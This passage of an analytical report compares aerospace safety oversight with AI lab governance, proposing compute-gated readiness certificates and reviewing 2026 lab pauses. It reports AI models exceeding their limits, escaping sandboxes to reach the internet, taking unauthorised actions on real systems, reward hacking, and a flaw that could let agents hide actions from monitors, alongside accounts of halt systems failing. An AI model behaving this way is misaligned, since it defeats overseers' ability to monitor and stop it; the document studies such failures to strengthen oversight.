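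Congress reformed this system in December 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA must approve the engineers who join such a unit, and it assigns its own staff to advise them. Managers who interfere with the engineers' work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.

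The Act kept delegation, so the conflict of interest remained. In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had left less room for interference. However, managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. A law against interference will probably deter managers from giving improper orders, but it is harder to enforce when the retaliation is a slightly smaller raise.

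The FAA has more control over another task it delegates, issuing an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. It took this task back from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and began sharing it again in 2025. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reported on 17 July that the agency had decided to let Boeing certify all aircraft of both types from the following week. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the decision followed an eight-month safety review. A company has a reason to protect employees who say no when its regulator can withdraw delegation and has recently done so.

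### The cap on 737 production

In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place, though nobody died. Later that month, the FAA stopped Boeing from increasing MAX production until it improved its quality, which in effect capped production at 38 aircraft a month. The FAA and Boeing agreed to track indicators including hours spent on rework, parts shortages, and unfinished jobs that moved down the assembly line with the aircraft.

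The FAA raised Boeing's limit to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025. It approved 47 in May 2026 (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*), 24% more than the limit set a little over two years earlier.

The FAA's limit on Boeing's production is one of the closest precedents for a rule that ties a company's growth to its safety. Boeing had to show that its factory was under control before it could build planes faster, and the FAA did not have to prove that faster production would cause a crash. The delay cost Boeing money. Each increase was also small enough for inspectors to see its effect on the factory before they allowed another.

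The cap's effect is harder to judge. Boeing built fewer than 38 aircraft a month for most of 2024, partly because of a strike, and got back to that rate only in the spring of 2025. For more than a year, the company's own problems limited production more than the FAA did. They may be limiting it again. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that production is taking longer than expected to settle at 47 a month because wings are arriving too slowly. Boeing hopes to reach 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

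The indicators measure the quality of factory work, because crashes are too rare to guide monthly decisions. A company under a cap has an incentive to improve the indicators in the easiest way, so inspectors still have to visit the factory. The FAA also had a simple quantity to limit, because aircraft are easy to count and later ones are no more capable than earlier ones.

### What makes a refusal stick

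Nobody has run a controlled test of these arrangements, and the organisations differ in many ways. The cases still suggest four conditions that help engineers refuse: their funding and careers are protected, someone outside the programme is responsible for waivers, they have independent access to data, and those who want to proceed bear the burden of proof.

Money and careers can affect people's judgement even if they never knowingly give in to pressure. Boeing's engineers have some legal protection, but their employer still decides their pay. In the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which the Board admired as much as SUBSAFE, the director serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast many project deadlines. By 2003, the programme had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident.

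Waivers need an owner outside the project who keeps count of them. A waiver that nobody reviews effectively replaces the requirement. When Columbia was lost, the shuttle had 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had left more than 36% of these unreviewed for ten years.

The authority also needs its own analysts and its own access to data. NASA's problem-tracking database included foam strikes only if managers had declared them In-Flight Anomalies, so any strike they classified as less serious was missing from the trend data. An independent reviewer who relied on that database would have underestimated the problem.

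The burden of proof may matter most. If objectors have to prove that a step is dangerous, then secure funding and good data help only those who can already prove it. The Columbia engineers could not prove it because managers had refused them the pictures. The Board asked readers to imagine that a manager had said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." SUBSAFE makes that demand routine by treating a missing record as a failure. As a result, some safe submarines wait in port while someone finds the paperwork, and the MIT study suggests that an authority has to keep those waits short to survive.

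## How could a lab enforce the rule from day to day?

An official's refusal can stop work only if the work needs that official's approval to continue. An AI lab could tie approval to computing power, much as a defence programme can tie it to the budget, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. The lab already has a scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. It could set the scheduler to reject any large job without a readiness certificate, a signed record that the job's safeguards have reached the level the rule requires.

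None of the leading labs has announced such a system, although OpenAI did something similar by hand in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a job could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume, and gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure environments. So a lab can withhold computing from particular jobs, and under a certificate system it would do so before an incident as well as after one.

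### One training run, from request to start

In a hypothetical lab, a research team asks for 20,000 chips for six weeks of reinforcement learning on a new model. The team states how capable it expects the model to become, which tools the model will use and which networks it can reach. A safety official outside the team sets the required readiness for each hazard, on the scale from 0 to 5, and compares it with the evidence. The lab has shown the required readiness for theft of the weights and escape from the sandbox. It has shown only level 3 for misbehaviour that the monitors miss, and the full run needs level 4. Nobody has yet tested the monitors on tasks as long as the ones this model will attempt.

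The official refuses the full run but certifies the first tenth of it. That part needs only level 3, because the model will still be weaker and work on shorter tasks. The certificate lists the model, the version of each safeguard, the permitted tools and the amount of computing, and the scheduler releases only that amount. Staff then test the monitors on the partly trained model. If the monitors reach level 4, the official certifies the rest.

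The lab also requires every machine to send its activity logs promptly, and the machines that hold 400 of the chips send theirs a day late. The official grants a waiver for 14 days, on condition that these machines run no code written by the model. The waiver register records the requirement, the reason, the substitute protection, the person who has to fix the problem and the expiry date. If the logs are still late on day 14, the scheduler stops using those machines. Two weeks without trouble don't count as a reason to renew, because shuttle managers made the mistake of reasoning that way about the O-rings. A second renewal has to go to the board.

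With a register, someone would also have to ask permission before even small departures, which labs now explain afterwards. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic prompting techniques out of some other tests. It judged the added risk minimal, and it was probably right.

The research lead in the example thinks splitting the run wastes ten days, and appeals to the board's safety committee. The committee has five working days to rule, and the run waits until it does. NASA often lets a manager proceed while a dissent is pending, but that makes little sense for a step that may be hard to undo. A safety engineer who finds the official too lenient can appeal the same way. One stubborn engineer could then delay every run, so the committee needs the power to dismiss a weak appeal within a day. It also needs its own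 technical staff, or it will defer to whichever side explains itself better.

Before the scheduler releases the chips, staff start a short trial job and order a stop without warning the people on duty. They time the response from the alert to the model's last output. During the real run, anyone on duty can stop the job, but only the official can restart it.

| Control | When it acts | Status in December 2026 |
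|---|---|---|
| Safety documentation | With the request | OpenAI calls for it before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and is still turning its guidelines into a framework |
| Named official who signs | At the decision | Anthropic has one, who decides jointly with the chief executive; an official outside management is a proposal |
| Certificate that releases chips | At the start | Proposal |
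| Waiver register with expiry dates | At the decision and during the run | Proposal |
| Appeal to the board | After the decision | OpenAI's board committee oversees decisions; an automatic hold during an appeal is a proposal |
| Tested way to stop a job | Before and during the run | OpenAI has a central halt system; a compulsory drill before each run is a proposal |

Researchers under pressure will find ways around a certificate. They could divide a large run into many small jobs, each below the size that needs approval, so the scheduler has to add up all the computing used on a model and any models built from it. Giving an existing model internet access takes hardly any computing, so network permissions need a certificate too. Someone outside the research division has to control the scheduler's settings, because otherwise the rule would depend on the division's goodwill.

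### Who could sign

Three labs already have people or committees with some of the official's duties. The table compares them against the four conditions that helped aerospace engineers refuse.

| Body | Protected pay and career | Control over exceptions | Own access to data | Burden of proof on those who want to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No, company leaders sit on it | No, it only recommends | Yes | Yes on paper, for High and Critical models |
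| OpenAI's board committee | Better, its members are directors | Oversees decisions | Mostly through management | The same |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | No, the officer is an employee | Shared with the chief executive | Yes | Partly, through the Risk Reports |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, its trustees hold no stake in the company | Only where a comparison with rivals matters | Briefings and outside reviews | Partly, through the same reports |
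| Google DeepMind's councils | No, they are internal | Review and approve plans | Yes | Yes, where a safety case is due |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the knowledge to judge a training run. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, it approves the company's accounts of how each kind of severe harm could happen. But the OpenAI leaders who can reject its advice on safeguards are also responsible for the company's products and growth. The Safety and Security Committee is further from commercial pressure because it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the business. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But this power applies to releases, and a committee that meets occasionally will learn about most training runs after they have started.

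Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to a named official who signs off on safety readiness. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer. This is a weakness because the person judging the models' risks also helped lead the research that produced them. The same objection applies to NASA, which allows some engineers a similar double role.

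The Trust has the independence the officer lacks, and it can choose members of Anthropic's board. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, approve the reviewers, and receive regular briefings. These powers let the Trust find out what is happening, but to stop a training run it would have to persuade the board or replace directors, which takes far longer than starting a run.

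Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named three bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reached a warning level: an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. In 2025, co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and the company's chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Senior people can get a decision obeyed, which a junior safety team may struggle to do, but they are also accountable for the company's progress.

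None of these bodies satisfies all four conditions. A lab could get closer by combining their strengths. The board committee could appoint an official with the Advisory Group's knowledge for a fixed term and set that official's pay. The official would need a staff large enough to process requests quickly, since the MIT study of NASA found that an overloaded authority loses its influence.

### How OpenAI stops a job

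OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in the company's research infrastructure in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail. If Control Room itself goes down, the models' output stops too, so an outage delays research but doesn't leave models running unsupervised.

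The company had a practical reason to build the system. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) connects it to a case in which an alert did not lead to the expected stop. A monitor and an off switch are of little use if the people who receive the alerts are slow to respond or unsure who should act.

The 35 seconds begin with the decision, and most of the delay comes earlier. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaced worrying activity. For a highest-priority alert, staff then had their 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. At those limits, the total is

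$$30\ \text{min} + 30\ \text{min} + 35\ \text{s} \approx 61\ \text{min}$$

An agent that runs one command every ten seconds would run 360 in the first hour and three or four in the last 35 seconds, so making the halt itself faster would hardly help. The most serious alerts may well arrive much faster, and OpenAI may have shortened these times since August.

For clear violations, a lab can automate the response instead of waiting for a person to decide. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its models offline and stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. This works because the condition is simple and a false alarm does little harm compared with a model escaping. Deception is harder to define, so people will still have to make most decisions about it.

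### Evaluators inside the lab

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators continuing access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, within days. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It also says that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, or settled how to fund them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) later said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. Accenture makes money by helping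 businesses adopt AI, so it has an indirect interest in Anthropic's success, which this standard may not cover.

According to the update, a team from METR had started work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

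*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. METR's November assessment was heavily redacted, but METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic therefore can't suppress an unwelcome conclusion, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

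Access to unpublished material has already proved useful. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outsiders could not have learned from the public report how close the estimate was to 2, which matters because a doubling of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

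OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment, and in November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors were good choices but that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

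Neither company has announced that its evaluators can stop a training run. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal authority, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees, some with close friends at AI companies. METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models. Gyges traces ten million dollars of its funding, through the RAND Corporation, to a grantmaker whose main backers invest in Anthropic.

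The point about legal power is right, and better access would not answer it. The size of METR's team worries me less than it worries Gyges, because a gate for frontier runs involves a few large decisions, and the Navy's submarine auditors also work from samples. The personal and financial ties are a reason to use several evaluators with different backers. Anthropic could end METR's access, but only in public and with some damage to its reputation. That may deter the company in an ordinary month, but perhaps not when a rival has just released something better.

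A lab could let evaluators delay a run without giving them the final decision. If they dispute a certificate, the scheduler would withhold the chips until the board committee rules. The committee would then have to decide before the run starts, with the objection in writing.

### Reports from staff

Employees will often notice a skipped test before any evaluator does. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy for reporting breaches of its scaling rules and protecting those who report them. It added reporting channels and an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation. The informal option is useful because people who see something odd are often unsure whether it breaks a rule, which makes it hard for them to accuse anyone.

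Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That is sensible if a team has ignored the officer, but it becomes awkward if the report is about a step the officer approved. In the invented lab, reports about a certificate would go to the board committee and the embedded evaluators, so the person who signed the certificate would not handle the complaint.

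California's SB 53 gives these promises legal force. It forbids developers to retaliate when staff who assess or manage the most serious risks report a grave danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what they have done about it. These protections cover staff with safety duties, so an ordinary research engineer who finds a problem may have to rely on more general employment law. As with Boeing's engineers, it is also easier to punish a developer for dismissing someone than for giving them a disappointing bonus.

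### What the law adds

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), they must also publish frameworks, and must report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

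The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The European Union's code of practice, which companies can choose to sign as a way of complying with the AI Act, goes somewhat further. It allows signatories to continue developing a model only if they find the risks acceptable, though each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

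These laws don't require a readiness certificate, but a lab that wrote one into its published framework would have a legal duty to use it. The Illinois auditors could compare the register of waivers with the scheduler's records. But that duty also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, since a precise promise is easier to break.

It also matters which document a company chooses to bind itself with. OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one California requires. That document mostly covers externally deployed models, and the instruction to halt development of a Critical model is instead in the separate Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could probably ignore that instruction without breaching its duty to follow the designated framework, though California also prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

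A lab can also change its rules. OpenAI's legal department oversees material changes, and the board committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary receive the update for oversight. The company publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore lawfully weaken a requirement, start a run the next day and tell the public a month later. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a stronger check, requiring its board to approve changes after consulting the Trust. Even so, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes were improvements, including the new powers for the Trust.

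AI researchers are learning quickly, so a lab should be able to change its rules. It could judge every run by the rules in force when the team requested it, unless the new ones are stricter. It could also publish any weaker rule 30 days before using it. A team that wanted an easier standard would then have to wait for it, and staff, evaluators and regulators would have a month to object.

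## Have AI labs kept to their safety checks under pressure?

A lab can have strict rules and a working off switch and still compromise on its safety checks when a launch date is close. Most of the evidence from 2023 to 2025 concerns safety work that OpenAI and Google cut short or reported late. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped valuable work more than once for safety reasons.

The evidence for the two periods comes from different sources. Many of the older accusations come from unnamed employees, and unhappy employees are the most likely to talk to reporters. The companies themselves announced the 2026 pauses, and companies tend to announce what makes them look good.

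### Promises and tests from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised 20%.

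Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In August 2024, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing for safety efforts across the whole company. That is a different promise, since many more kinds of work count towards it. The original was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company later has four times as many chips, a fifth of the old ones make up only

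$$\frac{0.2}{4} = 5\%$$

of the new total. OpenAI published no accounts that would have let outsiders check either version. Leike ran the team and signed his name to the complaint, so it is fairly safe to believe that the team ran short. The claim that it got far less than 20% depends on the unnamed sources.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post, again citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into one week to keep that date, and had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that a week had been enough to finish them but was not the best way to do it.

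The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with the project, that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o too persuasive for OpenAI's internal standards. OpenAI's published safety report rated the model's persuasiveness as medium, which the company's rules allowed. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the report came out in August, almost three months after the public got the model.

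In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the tests, that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had days to evaluate a new model, down from months. One of the eight, who had tested GPT-4, said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR said publicly that month that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and that more effort would probably have brought out more of the model's abilities.

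OpenAI's reply has some merit, since Anthropic's automated attacks on its own classifiers later did in two days what had taken people weeks. But automation speeds up the search for known problems much more than the discovery of new ones, and the GPT-4 tester was talking about new problems.

Labs have released models before publishing safety reports, as anyone can confirm by comparing the dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, in March 2025 and published a summary of its safety tests about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying the release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and a spokesperson said it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was keeping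 them. OpenAI had the better excuse, since it already had more capable models. Google's excuse was weak because the public could misuse an experimental model as easily as any other.

### What the labs held back in 2026

Six cases from 2026 are well enough documented to compare.

| Case | What triggered it | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause, announced 18 August | A security incident in July, and signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models meant for release | Research jobs that met new security controls |
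| OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run, until 28 August | The same | The run itself | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI's pause of 20 September to 1 October | A research model got onto the internet during training | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Work with less capable models |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | The company's own alignment tests | The planned October release | Work on later versions |
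| Anthropic's partial pause, disclosed 31 August | Models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, in-house ones briefly, and riskier RL tasks for several weeks | Other RL |
| Anthropic's delay, announced 30 November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research |

The restart conditions vary a good deal in precision.

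| Case | Stated condition for going ahead | Who judged it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring | OpenAI | Two weeks of RL, plus other delays |
| OpenAI's largest run | More evidence of alignment and of working safeguards | OpenAI | A late start |
| OpenAI's September pause | Proof that the gap was closed, and more attacks on the system | OpenAI | Up to 11 days of frontier work |
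| GPT-6.1 Astra | Meeting the company's "bar", which it did not publish | OpenAI | A product launch |
| Anthropic's partial pause | A real-time monitor, or a manual review | Anthropic | Several weeks of some RL |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Satisfactory safety and security progress by January | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

The September pause may have been shorter than its dates suggest. OpenAI wrote in its incident report that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates that wider decision to Friday 25 September. If so, most of OpenAI's frontier work stopped for about six days.

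None of the companies has said how much its pauses cost, though OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The September pause may also have helped OpenAI by freeing computing power, which was so short that month that the company had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan.

### OpenAI: a rule that worked late

OpenAI had a written duty to act in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It treated doubt as a reason to stop, as a readiness gate should, and the doubt was justified. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

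According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters after the July incident that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had shown how urgent they were. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the two-week pause came after the incident, "in order to harden our training infrastructure". Both accounts can be true, since the company had two reasons to pause.

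Either way, OpenAI's safety work had fallen behind its model development. Before the incident, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. In its technical report on the incident, it conceded that some early signals could, with hindsight, have led to an earlier response. It had also trained Astra to a Critical level before it had the safeguards its framework required for such a model.

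OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements. Twenty-three days later, a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) concluded that the upgrades made after July were insufficient. In arguing that the September run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would notice if it did. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring did flag the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts, the run should have ended about 45 minutes after the breach, but it continued for about 165 minutes.

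OpenAI had announced a strong procedure but apparently hadn't tested its most important part. But it responded to the failure more firmly than it had in July, by pausing almost all tool use by its best models.

OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a check can hold. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The lab's own tests found the fault before release. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

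The same episode shows how quickly a good safety result can go out of date. On 1 September, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model yet. In a simulated test, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, a newer version of Astra was not good enough to release. Because OpenAI had based the test on the Hugging Face incident, Astra's perfect score showed mainly that the company had dealt with a problem it already knew about.

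Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford thought such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield was less impressed by talk of slowing down and wanted governments to set enforceable boundaries.

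### Anthropic: an early freeze and a late admission

One of Anthropic's pauses came before any public incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what had gone wrong by the spring. Teams were producing RL environments, the tasks models train on, faster than the company's systems could vet them. A person had to decide on every environment that the automated review flagged, and a backlog was growing. Staff also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

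In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Its staff rebuilt the review process, flagged more than 10% of the environments, and required every repaired one to pass certification again before use. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before going back, which is very close to a readiness gate. Anthropic had also discarded three days of training in February after it saw signs of reward hacking.

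These steps are decent evidence that the company will slow down without a scandal forcing it to, but they were not enough. Some reviewers dismissed real flaws as false alarms, and the security work largely did not cover tests run by outside partners, where the July incidents happened. Anthropic admits that it had mostly relied on a single layer of defence there. In a later assessment of the incidents, it also wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

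To test how much the spring work had helped, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its faulty environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The company's released models did not behave nearly as badly, which supports Anthropic's view that cleaning up the environments prevented worse behavior. The result also shows how much the safety of its models depends on a review process that had fallen behind a few months earlier.

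Anthropic was less open in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on the 19th that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. On the 31st, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks after the July incidents. Going by those dates, the pause had probably begun before Anthropic made its claim about guardrails.

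Mills and Sabin (2026) pointed out the contrast in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Anthropic told them that the pauses were meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Anthropic could fairly say that its pause was narrower than OpenAI's, but anyone who relied on its public statements in mid-August would have got the wrong impression.

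Anthropic's November delay is the clearest case of a lab stopping before something goes wrong. ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's September pause, which followed an incident. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

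Safety was not ahead of capabilities in November either. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were not yet at the standard that more capable models require. The company had therefore paused general releases and limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Anthropic had found the shortfall itself and stopped before training a stronger model, which is the closest any of these cases comes to the strict rule.

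The condition for resuming is the weak part because "satisfied" sets no specific standard, and Anthropic has not published the results it wants to see by January. Outsiders have only the company's word that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November, although the evaluators now working inside it could presumably check.

### Nobody outside had to agree

In all six cases, the company that wanted to go ahead also decided when it was ready. OpenAI's restart on 1 October is the best documented. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. One was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the internet relies on. The tests were serious and turned up problems unrelated to the September gap.

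The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published the findings of a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems conducted earlier in the year. One of the flaws they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the patches. An outside check before the restart would have delayed OpenAI by a few more days.

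The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent could in principle provide some independent oversight. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the company's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is exercising less oversight than was intended under the restructuring agreements, and thinks the nonprofit may lack the staff and access to do more. The campaign acknowledges that much of the relevant information isn't public.

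### The resignations of autumn 2026

Several people who worked on these systems decided that the companies were not being careful enough. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

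Both critics used their own names and gave up their jobs, so their complaints deserve more weight than the same words from an anonymous source. Robinson's is more relevant to whether OpenAI keeps to its checks, because the person who writes the safety reports is well placed to see which tests staff finish and which they drop. But "broken" is a judgment, and readers can't assess it without knowing which check failed, on which model, and who decided to go ahead.

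OpenAI's answer was true, since it had by then paused twice and shelved a model, but it doesn't fully address the charge. A company with a poor safety culture can still stop after an embarrassing incident, and two of those three decisions came after such an incident.

Anthropic could keep every one of its safety checks and still not answer Coxon's objection, which is that building such models at all is irresponsible at present. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he personally puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considers current models low-risk. Coxon and Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, may therefore disagree less about the danger than about what to do about it.

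On 8 October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Mass departures would hurt a lab's reputation and hiring, which might make its leaders more careful, but they would also remove the people most likely to object to a weak test. The MIT study of NASA treated recruitment as a sign of an authority's health, so a lab should probably treat the departure of its safety staff as a warning, whatever it thinks of their reasons.

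The resignations may have done some good by adding outside pressure. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links OpenAI's more cautious tone in September to the resignations, viral warnings from former researchers and the security disclosures. Lawmakers were also pressing for a slowdown. The record of 2026 is harder to interpret because a pause also helped a company's reputation in those months. Anthropic had been a public company for 11 days when it announced its delay, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. Other news may explain the rise, but investors evidently did not punish the company.

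### The same habits as at NASA?

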